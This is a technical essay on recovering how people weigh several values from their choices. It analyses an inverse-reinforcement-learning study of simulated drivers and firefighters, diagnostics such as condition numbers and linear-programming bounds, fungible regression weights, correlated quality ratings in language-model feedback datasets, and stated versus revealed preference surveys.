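Across all ten drivers, the combined weight of sustainability and efficiency was never off by more than about 0.08, while individual weights were off by up to 0.22. Because the weights sum to 1, the weight on comfort was also nearly right. The algorithm had trouble dividing the combined weight between sustainability and efficiency. For the driver with true weights (0, 0.67, 0.33), it assigned 42% of the combined weight to sustainability, when the true share was zero.

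Whenever a driver gave one value more weight than another, the average learned weights still ranked the two in the same order. In this experiment, they were therefore enough to identify which value mattered most to a driver.

### Where the algorithm stops

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that different weightings can explain the same routes, but they don't discuss which one the algorithm will return. In step 6, once the computed and real counts agree, every term in the sum is zero, so the weights stop changing. The algorithm therefore stops at the first weighting it reaches in the feasible set, and that weighting depends on where it started.

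In the earlier example, routes A, B and C take 10, 12 and 9 units of time and use 10, 9 and 13 units of fuel. A deterministic driver who takes A could have any time weight from 1/3 to 3/4. Suppose the algorithm starts with weights of 0.2 on time and 0.8 on fuel, for which B is best. B takes 2 more units of time than A and uses 1 less unit of fuel, so with a step size of 0.05, the time weight rises by 0.10 and the fuel weight falls by 0.05. B is still best at the new weights of 0.30 and 0.75, so the algorithm takes another step, to 0.40 and 0.70. Now A is best, which matches the driver's route, and the search ends. Rescaled so that the weights sum to 1, the time weight is 0.36.

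Other starting points lead to other answers:

| Starting weight on time | Best route at the start | Steps taken | Final weight on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | B | 2 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | A | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | C | 2 | 0.67 |

All three answers reproduce her choice. Her true weight affected them only by making her take A, and any weight between 1/3 and 3/4 would have led to the same choice. If the search starts inside the feasible set, as it does from 0.5, the "learned" weight is the initial guess.

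Zhao and Liang explain that the principle of maximum entropy is used to choose among probability distributions over decisions when several fit. Once the algorithm has matched a deterministic driver's routes, the principle gives no reason to prefer one feasible weighting to another.

This account assumes that the match in Roadworld was exact. As written, step 4 gives every road some probability, so the computed counts could never exactly equal those of a deterministic driver. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report errors of exactly zero, so for this network they presumably chose the single best road instead of using probabilities.

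The paper reports only the average learned weights over ten runs, not the starting weights or the result of each run. But its accuracy figures suggest that the runs ended in different places. For the driver who weighs all three values equally, the average learned weights were (0.335, 0.351, 0.314), very close to the true ones. Yet the average accuracy on random pairs was only 0.983, with a fairly large spread of 0.02 between runs. The driver with weights (0.33, 0.67, 0) had larger errors in her average weights, of up to 0.047, but an accuracy of 0.996. The most likely reason is that the equal-weights driver's runs had errors in different directions, which cancelled in the average. Errors in the other driver's third weight can't cancel, because its true value is zero and weights are never negative, so every error is upwards.

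The published weights also put a lower bound on the size of the feasible set. Each constraint on a deterministic driver's weights is a linear inequality, so any mixture of two feasible weightings is also feasible. For the driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), every weighting on the line between the true and learned weights therefore reproduces all her routes. The weight on time falls from 0.67 to 0.45 along this line, and the weight on fuel rises from 0 to 0.15. The full set may be considerably larger.

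### How much does positive correlation explain?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to the positive correlation between sustainability and efficiency. They give the example of primary roads, which are better than residential roads for both fuel use and travel time. However, they report no correlation coefficient, and their cost table only moderately supports this explanation.

Across the six road types, counting each once, fuel and time have a correlation of only about 0.32. In 4 of the 15 possible pairs of road types, one type uses less fuel but takes longer than the other. For example, a tertiary road uses 7 units of fuel where a primary road of the same length uses 12, but takes 3.5 times as long.

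The correlation across actual segments is higher, because a long segment uses more fuel and takes more time than a short one of the same type. If all six road types were equally common, the correlation would be about 0.67 if the standard deviation of segment lengths were half their mean, and about 0.82 if it equalled their mean. But a driver chooses between whole routes, so length affects her choice only to the extent that the routes to her destination differ in length, and a long detour is usually worse on both fuel and time.

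The simulated drivers' average scores are better evidence because they reflect whole routes. The driver who cares only about time uses 2.4% more fuel than the driver who cares only about fuel, and the fuel-only driver spends 1.0% more time than the time-only driver. The driver who cares only about comfort uses 22% more fuel than the fuel-only driver and spends 13% more time than the time-only driver. These averages contain some sampling error, but the contrast is large. Among the routes worth taking, fuel and time hardly conflict with each other, but both conflict with comfort.

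Even a large change in the weights can make almost no difference to these scores. The driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), who ignores fuel, has average scores of −6.798, −8.991 and −4.819. The driver who weighs all three values equally has −6.796, −8.993 and −4.819. The two presumably take the same route on nearly every trip.

The paper is probably right that correlation contributed to the errors, but correlation can't be the whole explanation. When a driver chooses deterministically from a fixed list of routes, a range of weights fits her choices even if her values are uncorrelated. Comfort provides a partial test. Across road types, its costs correlate at about −0.61 with fuel and −0.65 with time, so choices that trade comfort against the other two values should be common. Yet for the driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), the learned weight on comfort was too high by 0.075. Some of this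 error may have come from moving weight between fuel and time, if a unit of weight on one affects routes more than a unit on the other. The rest would have to come from the limited choice of routes.

### The firefighters, whose weights came out right

In the same study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied the algorithm to simulated firefighters and recovered the weights almost perfectly. They based this scenario on *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025), which proposes training firefighters for value conflicts in simulated emergencies.

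A firefighter in a burning high-rise building cares about professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible. In the Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues version, there are 400 possible situations, which differ in features such as the intensity of the fire and the number of people inside. The firefighter takes up to 50 actions, each of which earns a score on both values:

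| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants (moderate fire, little knowledge of the building) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively, with equipment | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively, without equipment | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge of the building | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Any of the five actions when it is pointless | −1.0 | −1.0 |

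Evacuating an empty building is an example of a pointless action. An action that incapacitates the firefighter also scores −1.0 on both values.

This experiment used six weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2. With the true value scores, the learned weights matched the true ones to three decimal places. The scores that a model learned from comparisons were less accurate than in Roadworld, but with them the largest error in the weights was 0.002.

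In that second case, the computed behaviour differed slightly from the firefighters' behaviour, with an average difference in the counts below 0.005. Roadworld had the closer match in behaviour but larger errors in the weights, so anyone who judged the weights by how closely the behaviour matched would have trusted the less accurate weights.

The firefighters' weights came out right even though their values, professionalism and proximity, are positively correlated across the actions in the table. The correlation is about 0.80 if each line counts once, with a separate line for each of the five pointless actions, compared with 0.32 for fuel and time across road types. It is this high because the pointless actions score −1.0 on both values. Among the six useful actions, the correlation is about −0.56. A firefighter who has to decide between evacuating people and studying the building faces a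 trade-off whether or not the pointless actions are available. A correlation over everything the agent could do can therefore be misleading about the choices that reveal her weights.

The firefighters also choose noisily, unlike the drivers. Suppose a firefighter in the situation in the table considers only immediate scores and has to choose between updating her knowledge and evacuating. She updates her knowledge 25% of the time with a weight of 0.2 on professionalism, and 32% with a weight of 0.4. A deterministic firefighter would evacuate every time with either weight.

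For noisy firefighters, the counts therefore keep changing as the weights change, and the algorithm has no wide region of perfect matches in which to stop early. Their average scores also change steadily. Each 0.2 shift in weight towards professionalism raised the average professionalism score by 0.11 to 0.14 and lowered the average proximity score by 0.09 to 0.14.

The experiment also made the task easier by generating the firefighters' behaviour with the same soft rule that the algorithm uses in step 4, so the algorithm had the right model of the noise, including its level. An observer of real firefighters would have to estimate both the form of the noise and its level, and could get them wrong.

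### An experiment that would separate the causes

The two experiments differ in at least two ways that matter. The drivers are deterministic while the firefighters are noisy, and fuel and time conflict less among good routes than professionalism and proximity do among useful actions. The experiments also differ in the number of values and the kind of task, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

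A better comparison would use the same Roadworld network and change one thing at a time. For example, swapping the fuel figures for residential and tertiary roads would reduce the correlation between fuel and time across road types from 0.32 to 0.04. The experimenter would also need to check that the correlation had fallen among competing routes, because drivers choose between routes. Each version of the network would need both deterministic and noisy drivers with the same ten weightings, giving four combinations.

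If correlation was the main cause of the wrong weights in Roadworld, the deterministic drivers' weights should be recovered much more accurately after the swap. If the main cause was that deterministic drivers reveal only a limited set of inequalities, the swap should help little, but adding noise should help a lot. The two causes probably reinforce each other, because correlation makes trade-offs rare and a deterministic driver reveals nothing about her weights unless she faces a trade-off.

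For the noisy drivers, the algorithm's accuracy depends on how many trips it gets. With exact counts, as in the original study, it should recover the drivers' weights on both versions of the network unless fuel and time are collinear. To measure how much correlation reduces accuracy, the experimenter would have to supply limited samples, perhaps of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trips, and compare the errors on the two networks.

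A simpler test could use the same network and drivers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could rerun the search for the driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67) from many starting points, including all the weight on fuel, all on comfort and all on time, and record where each run ends. If runs that match the counts exactly end at different weights, the distance between those weights is a lower bound on the uncertainty in hers, which can't be seen in an average over the ten runs.

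## Checking whether a dataset can separate the values

An observer with a record of someone's trips can test how well the record separates time from fuel before trusting any weights estimated from it. Seven checks cover most of what can go wrong. The first two need only the options' scores, so he can run them before fitting a model.

### 1. Take differences within each choice

For each choice, the observer subtracts the scores of every rejected option from those of the chosen one, which gives one row of the matrix *D* per rejected option. Raw scores can be badly misleading, as in these three trips:

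| Trip | Faster route | More economical route | Cost of saving one litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across town | 10 min, 0.9 l | 12 min, 0.8 l | 20 min |
| To the next town | 30 min, 2.6 l | 33 min, 2.4 l | 15 min |
| To the coast | 60 min, 5.2 l | 64 min, 4.9 l | 13 min |

Across the six routes, time and fuel have a correlation of 0.99, yet every trip offers a trade-off between them. The raw correlation can also be low when the data can't separate the two values. If some trips cross mountains, the climb adds fuel to every route on those trips, which can lower the correlation even when the differences in time and fuel between routes on the same trip are exactly proportional.

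The observer can only subtract options he knows about. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers learn from travel records, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that an analyst does not see which routes a traveller considered. If he generates a list of options, the estimates can be wrong unless he corrects for how he made the list. For example, if his list includes a slow, economical lane the driver has never heard of, he will think she turned it down to save time and will overestimate her weight on time.

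### 2. Count the trade-offs

Suppose the observer has data on five trips, each with a choice of two routes. The chosen routes saved (3, 2), (5, 4), (2, 1), (−1, 4) and (3, −2), where the first number is the time saved and the second is the fuel saved relative to the other route. A negative number means the chosen route was worse on that measure, so only the last two trips involve a trade-off.

With three or more values, it helps to count, for each pair, the choices in which the two conflict. A driver who often gives up comfort to save both time and fuel reveals something about her weight on comfort, but little about how she weighs time against fuel.

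Many trade-offs can still reveal little about the weights. The two trade-offs above have break-even weights on time of 0.8 and 0.4, at which the driver would be indifferent. If a thousand trade-offs all broke even at 0.8, a deterministic driver's choices would show only whether her weight on time is above or below 0.8. The observer should therefore also list the break-even weights, and set aside any trade-off smaller than the error in his scores.

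### 3. Compute the rank, the condition number and the expected errors

The observer checks that the rank of *D* equals the number of values, then uses the *condition number* to measure how close *D* is to losing rank. He rescales the columns of *D* to the same size and divides the matrix's largest singular value by its smallest. This ratio is the largest change in the predicted totals that a weight change of a given size can produce, divided by the smallest. For two values with mean differences of zero, it equals √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is 4.4 when ρ = 0.9 and 14 when ρ = 0.99.

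The first three of the five trips have rank 2, so they pass the rank test, but their condition number is 15. With all five trips it falls to 1.5, close to the ideal value of 1, although five trips are too few to estimate anything precisely. The condition number does not measure how many trips there are or how noisily the driver chooses. The inverse of the information matrix depends on both, and gives the standard errors the observer should expect. He has to guess the coefficients to compute it, so he should try several guesses.

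People used to linear regression often look at the *variance inflation factor* instead. It equals 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of one predictor's variance that the other predictors explain. For logit models it is only a rough guide, as an example with 100 trips shows. On 80 of them, one route is better than the other by 1 on both time and fuel. On the other 20, one route is better by 2 on time and worse by 2 on fuel. The driver cares only about time, with coefficients of 3 for time and 0 for fuel.

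The standard formula subtracts each column's average. If the observer always lists the faster route first, every row is (1, 1) or (2, −2). These two points lie on a straight line, so the factor is infinite. If he lists the routes in random order, the averages are close to zero and the factor is about 1, the best possible value. The order does not affect the logit estimates.

The formula also counts every trip equally, whereas the information in a logit choice is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). On the 20 trade-off trips, this driver takes the faster route 99.8% of the time, so those trips contribute very little information. Weighting each trip by *p*(1 − *p*) raises the factor from 1 to 5.1, and the standard error of the fuel coefficient is about 1.2.

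### 4. Find the smallest and largest feasible weights

For a deterministic driver, the observer can compute the exact range of each weight by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The constraints are that no weight is negative, the weights sum to 1, and each chosen option scores at least as high as the options it was chosen over. He runs the program twice per value, once to minimise its weight and once to maximise it.

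With two values, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. If *w* is the weight on time, a trip with savings (*t*, *f*) requires *wt* + (1 − *w*)*f* ≥ 0:

| Saving in time | Saving in fuel | Condition | Limit on *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3*w* + 2(1 − *w*) ≥ 0 | none |
| 5 | 4 | 5*w* + 4(1 − *w*) ≥ 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 2*w* + (1 − *w*) ≥ 0 | none |
| −1 | 4 | −*w* + 4(1 − *w*) ≥ 0 | at most 0.8 |
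| 3 | −2 | 3*w* − 2(1 − *w*) ≥ 0 | at least 0.4 |

The weight on time lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't tell which value matters more to her. Suppose she makes one more trip, on which she loses 2 in time to save 2 in fuel. She would choose this only if −2*w* + 2(1 − *w*) ≥ 0, or *w* ≤ 0.5. The range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.5, and he now knows that, in these units, she cares at least as much about fuel as about time.

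With three or more values, the separate ranges of the weights can make the feasible set look larger than it is, because the weights may not be able to reach their extremes together. The observer can also minimise and maximise the difference between two weights. If the minimum is positive, he knows that the first weight is larger than the second.

A road network has too many routes to list, so he can start with a few constraints, find weights that satisfy them, and compute the best route under those weights. If that route scores higher than the one she took, he adds the comparison as a new constraint and repeats the process until no route scores higher than hers.

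Linear programming treats every score and choice as free of error. If the fuel saving on the fourth trip was really 3, the upper limit should have been 0.75. If the driver even once gives up 5 units of fuel to save 1 unit of time, her weight on time must be at least 0.83, which contradicts the limit of 0.8, so no weighting fits. This could be because she chooses noisily, she cares about something else, or the scores are wrong, and the linear program can't show which.

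### 5. Show how all the weights vary together

A noisy driver's choices don't completely rule out any weighting, so the observer has to show how well each one fits. Separate error bars for the two coefficients show this poorly. In the earlier case of 400 choices with a correlation of 0.99, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.71. If both estimates are 0.5, both 95% intervals run from about −0.9 to 1.9, and a reader might conclude that the driver cares about neither time nor fuel. But the estimates sum to 1 with a standard error of only 0.10, so she clearly cares about at least one of them. A plot of the two coefficients together would show a long, thin ridge along which their sum stays close to 1.

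A *profile likelihood* can summarise the ridge. The observer fixes *w* at each value from 0 to 1 in turn, finds the sharpness that fits best and records the log-likelihood. The values of *w* whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest form an approximate 95% interval.

For the five trips, the profile is flat from 0.4 to 0.8. A driver with any weight in this range would almost certainly make all five choices if she were sharp enough, so the data can't distinguish between these weights. Allowing for noise more than doubles the range, giving an approximate 95% interval from about 0.15 to 1, although five trips are too few for the 95% to be accurate.

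A Bayesian analysis would instead report the joint posterior distribution of the weights and the sharpness. The analysis needs a prior, and when the data are weak, the posterior stays close to that prior. Plotting the two side by side shows this. Neither method protects against a wrong noise model.

### Weights that fit almost equally well

Statistical intervals for the weights shrink as trips accumulate, even if a very different weighting would predict the driver's choices nearly as well. Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, showed that such alternatives exist in linear regression. Least squares gives one best set of weights, but with at least three predictors, infinitely many sets share the same slightly worse fit. Waller calls these sets *fungible*, meaning interchangeable.

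To compute them, let *b* be the least-squares weights on standardised predictors, *R*² their fit and θ the loss of fit one is willing to accept. Then:

1. Draw some random weights and remove the part whose predictions correlate with those from *b*.
2. Rescale what remains so that its predictions have variance 1, and call the result *u*.
3. Compute *a* = *cb* + √(*c*θ) × *u*, where *c* = (*R*² − θ)/*R*².

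Every *a* made this way has a fit of exactly *R*² − θ. With two predictors, *u* can point only in one direction or its opposite, so there are two solutions. Waller's R function *fungible* computes *a* from the correlations among the predictors, their correlations with the outcome and the required correlation, √*c*, between the two sets of predictions.

UCLA's *How can I generate fungible regression weights* gives an example that predicts the writing scores of 200 students from their scores in reading, maths and science. Least squares explains 46.7% of the variance. Accepting 46.2% instead allows these weights:

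| Weights | Reading | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.255 | 0.316 | 0.211 |
| Largest weight on reading | 0.350 | 0.257 | 0.166 |
| Largest weight on maths | 0.197 | 0.408 | 0.163 |
| Largest weight on science | 0.208 | 0.267 | 0.303 |

Giving up half a percentage point of explained variance is enough to make any of the three subjects the most important. Adding students would not narrow these ranges if the correlations stayed the same, because the calculation doesn't use the sample size. Random draws can miss the extremes, so *Locating the Extrema of Fungible Regression Weights* (Waller and Jones, 2009) gives methods for finding the fungible weights most and least similar in direction to the least-squares weights.

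The same idea works for choices if the observer uses the average log-likelihood per choice in place of *R*². Suppose a driver's true coefficients are 0.5 for both time and fuel, and the observer considers the alternative that she ignores fuel, with coefficients of 1 and 0. Under the approximation for weak preferences, the alternative lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.06 per choice when ρ = 0, but only by about 0.0006 when ρ = 0.99. The observer could detect the smaller loss with a very large dataset. But a slight flaw in the model would be enough to make the wrong weighting fit better than the right one, so with ρ = 0.99 the observer should distrust even a narrow confidence interval.

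### 6. Refit from many starting points

The observer runs the algorithm from many starting points and keeps every result that fits equally well, since a single run may stop at any of them. This check is useful when linear programming is impractical, and it also reveals runs that got stuck at a poor fit.

The runs can agree even when the data cannot identify the weights. Many programs add a small penalty for large weights. If two values are collinear and on the same scale, a penalty on the squared weights makes every run give the two values equal weight, whatever the driver cares about. Changing or removing the penalty will show whether the agreement came from the data.

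### 7. Simulate agents with known weights

Tran and colleagues accept good predictions of trips left out of the fitting as evidence of predictive performance only, although such predictions are often presented as evidence for a model. To assess whether a method recovers what travellers care about, they require interventions or data generated with known parameters.

The observer can produce such data from his own records. He keeps the real trips and their options, picks a weighting and a sharpness, and simulates which routes a driver with those preferences would take. He then runs his full procedure on the simulated choices and compares the result with the weights he picked. He needs to repeat this for many weightings, because a procedure that always returned an even split would do perfectly on a simulated driver who cares equally about both values.

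All deterministic drivers with a time weight between 0.4 and 0.8 make the same choices on the five trips. If the procedure returns 0.6 for these choices, the estimate is correct for a driver whose weight is 0.6 but off by 0.15 for drivers with weights of 0.45 and 0.75. A plot of estimated against true weights would be flat across this range.

Simulation can expose almost any fault in the procedure, including programming errors, but not a false assumption shared by the simulated drivers and the fitted model. Some simulated drivers should therefore violate the model's assumptions, for instance by overlooking one of the routes on half of all days.

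### Time and fuel on real roads

*Optimizing route choice for lowest fuel consumption* (Ericsson, Larsson and Brundell-Freij, 2006) examined 109 real journeys of more than five minutes in Lund, Sweden. In 46% of them, the driver had not taken the most fuel-efficient route, and doing so would have saved 8.2% of the fuel on average. This compares the most efficient route with the one the driver took, so it does not show how often the most efficient and fastest routes differ, forcing a trade-off between time and fuel.

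The full paper, which Larsson (2009) reprints in *Förarstöd för lägre bränsleförbrukning och minskade emissioner*, also reports travel times. On these 50 journeys, the most fuel-efficient route would also have saved 8.5% of the time. On average, the drivers chose routes that were worse on both time and fuel, which no weighting of the two can explain. They may not have known the better route, or may have cared about something else, such as avoiding narrow streets. These journeys did still involve trade-offs, because the fastest route saved no significant fuel over the driver's own and so probably used more than the most fuel-efficient one.

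Some of these differences may come from errors in the scores. Ericsson and colleagues gave each street the average fuel use of its class, and the 95% confidence intervals for these averages were typically ±10%. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth*, note that other researchers often compute fuel use from speed alone. If fuel per kilometre depends only on speed, a road's fuel use is a function of its length and travel time. Some of the correlation between time and fuel then comes from the formula, and an observer estimating weights may miss trade-offs that real drivers face.

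Researchers comparing particular routes have sometimes found a large trade-off between travel time and energy use. *Field Evaluation of Energy and Environmental Impacts of Driver Route Choice Decisions* (2007) used second-by-second GPS data to compare a highway with a shorter, slower arterial road. The arterial road took 17% longer and used about 23% less energy. If time and energy use are both expressed as fractions of the highway's, the break-even weight on time is 0.23/(0.17 + 0.23), or about 0.58. If a driver's weight might be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, their choice between these two roads would therefore be quite informative.

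Other comparisons have found much smaller differences. *A Holistic Approach for Equity-aware Carbon Reduction of Ridesharing Platforms* (2024) found that the most fuel-efficient route added less than 1% to the distance and less than 2.5% to the time, and did not always save much fuel. If the fuel figures were as uncertain as those for Lund, an observer could easily misjudge which of two such routes used less fuel.

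The type of car matters too. Ahn, Bichiou and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Eco-Routing Model Development and Evaluation for Battery Electric Vehicles*, simulated morning traffic in Los Angeles and compared ordinary routing with routing that also considered energy:

| Congestion | Fuel saved by petrol cars | Energy saved by electric cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 13.5% |
| Slight | 4.3% | 14.2% |
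| Moderate | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| High | 10.6% | 10.7% |

On empty roads, the petrol cars could save almost no fuel by changing routes, so we could learn little from their route choices about how drivers weigh time against fuel. Electric cars recover energy when they brake and are more efficient on slow arterial roads than on highways. When Ahn and colleagues routed them purely to save energy, their average travel time rose significantly. Records from electric cars should therefore contain more useful trade-offs between time and energy.

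However, these savings are differences between whole traffic patterns, and rerouting thousands of cars changes the congestion each one meets. In heavy congestion, the routing that considered energy also cut average travel time by up to 10.1%. Comparing an individual driver's options requires holding the traffic fixed.

How a navigation app presents routes can also affect which trade-offs appear in the data. According to Google, its Maps app recommends the most energy-efficient route when it takes about as long as the fastest one. Accepting that recommendation adds almost no travel time, so it reveals little about how a driver weighs time against energy use. When the efficient route takes significantly longer, the app shows the relative savings and lets the driver compare the routes. An analyst with logs from the app should count trips of this second kind separately.

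### Rated qualities of language-model answers

Developers of language models often have people rate each answer on several qualities. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a dataset of about 37,000 such ratings, and Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe its successor, with two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. In both, annotators gave scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues report how the other four correlate with helpfulness:

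| Quality | Correlation in HelpSteer | Correlation in HelpSteer2 | Implied share of trade-offs in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 11% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 44% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 48% |

The last column uses the formula arccos(ρ)/π from the discussion of random routes. Using it here assumes that the differences in ratings between two answers to the same prompt have the same correlation as the raw ratings, which may be wrong. The dataset is public, so anyone can check this by computing the differences.

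If the assumption holds, one answer would be more helpful and the other more correct in only about one pair in nine. Suppose people with weak preferences chose between the two answers in each pair, and the differences in helpfulness and in correctness were each rescaled to a variance of 1. All 10,681 choices would give each of the two coefficients a standard error of about 0.06, which is enough to separate them if everyone shares the same weighting. A hundred choices by a single user would give a standard error of about 0.6, which is nearly useless for a user with a sharpness of 1, whose coefficients lie between 0 and 1.

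Part of the correlation may come from the annotators, because the same people rated both helpfulness and correctness, and someone who likes an answer may score it highly on everything. Agreement between annotators was 0.79 for each quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, which corresponds to a reliability of roughly 0.92 for an average of three annotators. If their errors on the two qualities were independent, the correlation between the averages should not be much above 0.92, but it is 0.94. The calculation is approximate, but it suggests that some errors affect both ratings.

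A correlation with helpfulness is also different from a weight. Wang and colleagues take verbosity's lower correlation to mean that length influenced the annotators less. But they attribute the fall for coherence to the answers, which stronger models wrote and which were nearly all coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. People may care a great deal about coherence, but their ratings can't show it when almost every answer is coherent.

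These correlations matter for *multi-attribute reward models*, which score an answer on several qualities instead of giving it one overall mark. Wang and colleagues train theirs to predict the five ratings directly, so it can learn each score even though the ratings are correlated. The correlations become a problem when a developer combines the scores into a single number. Suppose one developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and correctness 0.3, and another does the reverse. If the scores are standardised and have a correlation of 0.94, the two totals have a correlation of 0.99 and rank only about 4% of random pairs differently. A benchmark of ordinary pairs would barely distinguish the two weightings, even if one developer had badly misjudged how much users care about correctness. Verbosity is easier to separate from helpfulness because the two are almost uncorrelated.

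One can also treat helpfulness as the total and estimate how much each of the other four qualities contributes to it. *HelpSteer* reports such a regression, and all four weights were statistically significant. With so many ratings, even a small weight can be significant. How well the weights can be separated depends on how the four qualities correlate with each other. The published figures for HelpSteer2 imply only that the correlation between correctness and coherence lies between 0.18 and 0.76. Even at 0.76, the variance inflation factor for those two would be about 2.4, which is manageable with over 20,000 rated answers.

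*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) counts how often annotators' written reasons for a preference contain words related to each quality. About 49% of the reasons mention correctness, 50% coherence and 31% verbosity. These shares don't measure how much weight annotators gave each quality, and they depend on how much annotators write. The reasons in an earlier dataset were more than twice as long and mentioned every quality more often.

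*PersonaFeedback* (2025) tests whether models can adapt answers to a particular user. The five HelpSteer qualities, as estimated by a reward model, had little correlation with personalisation, which suggests that personalisation is a separate value. But in the easy part of the dataset, which often compares a general answer with a personalised one, picking the more verbose answer was notably accurate. An observer who used only those comparisons could conclude that someone prefers personalised answers when they actually prefer long ones.

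*PrefPalette* (2025) trains a model to learn which qualities matter to different online communities. It checks the result for a history forum by correlating individual qualities with the community's preferences. Verbosity, which the model rated as important there, had a correlation of only 0.12. For three of the other qualities, annotators compared just 100 pairs per quality, so those correlations have a standard error of about 0.1. Checking one quality at a time also can't separate qualities that occur together. If detailed comments are usually more stimulating, both qualities will correlate with preference even if readers care about only one.

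## Collecting choices that separate the values

When a dataset fails these checks, the observer can collect better data, and a few dozen well-chosen trade-offs may be enough. He can ask her about hypothetical trips, study decisions she makes when the outcome is uncertain, or watch her on different roads. Asking is usually cheapest and gives him the most control, but her answers may not match what she does.

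### Designing hypothetical trips

Transport economists call choices between hypothetical trips *stated preferences* and choices on real trips *revealed preferences*. In a stated-preference survey, the researcher sets each route's travel time and fuel use, and so can offer trade-offs that no real road provides.

In an *orthogonal design*, he picks the questions so that the differences in time and fuel are uncorrelated. For example, he can ask four questions equally often, in which route A's advantages over route B in time and fuel are (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, −1) and (1, −2), and randomise which route he lists first. The correlation is then zero. But in half of the questions one route is better on both, and the answers to those mostly show how sharply the driver responds to differences.

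In an *efficient design*, he starts from a guess at the driver's coefficients, computes the information matrix for each possible set of questions, and picks the set with the smallest expected errors. A common criterion is the determinant of the matrix, because a larger determinant means a smaller joint confidence region. For a driver with a sharpness of 2 and equal weights, asking only (2, −1) and (1, −2) beats the orthogonal design by this criterion. It also gives a better estimate of her weight on time, but only if the guess was right:

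| True weight on time | Standard error after 100 questions, orthogonal design | Standard error after 100 questions, trade-offs only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as the researcher guessed | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

A driver who puts a weight of 0.9 on time takes the faster route in 97% of the (2, −1) questions and 80% of the (1, −2) questions, so her answers carry little information. An orthogonal design is safer when the researcher knows little about her. He can also run a small pilot survey to improve his guess, or choose questions that do reasonably well under several guesses. In either case he needs more than one exchange rate, because a hundred copies of (1, −1) would give a matrix of rank 1.

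### Do people choose as they say they would?

Brownstone and Small (2005), in *Valuing Time and Reliability*, compared commuters' actual choices with answers to hypothetical questions, using studies of two road-pricing projects in Southern California where commuters could pay a toll for a faster trip. Based on their actual choices, commuters valued an hour saved on the morning commute at $20 to $40, more than twice the value estimated from the hypothetical answers.

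This is a large difference in the weights. If the scores are in minutes and dollars, valuing time at $30 an hour gives it a weight of 0.33, and valuing it at $15 an hour gives it a weight of 0.20. A commuter would pay $5 to save 15 minutes at the higher figure but not at the lower one.

Unfamiliar questions are an unlikely explanation because, as Brownstone and Small (2004) point out in a preprint of the same paper, the surveys described real situations that travellers had faced or knew about. They also note that the decision to pay the toll was fairly independent of other travel choices, such as whether to use public transport, which makes the observed choices easier to interpret than most.

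The paper concludes that stated preferences would undervalue projects that reduce congestion. But observed choices can mislead too. If a driver believes the toll road saves her 20 minutes when it saves 10, she will pay up to what 20 minutes are worth to her, and an analyst who uses the true saving will overestimate her value of time by a factor of two.

A common response to the problem is to use both kinds of data. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, proposed fitting one model to observed choices and stated intentions together, while allowing for biases and random errors in the stated ones. A simple version for two routes is:

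log-odds on the road = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂

log-odds in the survey = μ(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂) + δ

The scale μ allows for the driver's survey answers responding more or less strongly to differences between the roads than her real choices do, and δ allows for a constant bias, such as a tendency to claim that she would take the quieter road. Both equations share the coefficients β₁ and β₂, so we can estimate the trade-offs from the survey and use the real trips to learn how she behaves on the road.

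The gain can be large. In the earlier example, 400 trips with a correlation of 0.99 left a standard error of 1.41 on the difference between the two coefficients. Adding 50 trips of the same kind would reduce it to 1.33, while adding 50 hypothetical trips with uncorrelated differences would reduce it to 0.38. The second figure assumes that her answers are as noisy as her real choices and that her weights are the same in both settings.

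That last condition matters because μ and δ cannot account for the gap that Brownstone and Small found. The ratio of the time coefficient to the money coefficient differed between the two datasets, and multiplying both coefficients by μ leaves that ratio unchanged. If the researcher forces the ratio to be the same in both datasets, the estimate will lie closer to the ratio in whichever dataset contains more information about it. When time and cost are highly correlated across the real trips, that dataset is the survey, which may be the less trustworthy of the two.

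He can instead give the survey its own coefficient for money. The survey then no longer helps him compare time with money, but it can still help him weigh a third value. He could use real toll choices to find what a minute is worth, and the survey to find how drivers weigh a minute saved against a more predictable journey. Brownstone and Small report that some of the studies separated cost, time and reliability by combining the two kinds of data. In an earlier version of the paper (2002), they add that travellers' values differed considerably, for reasons that were hard to isolate.

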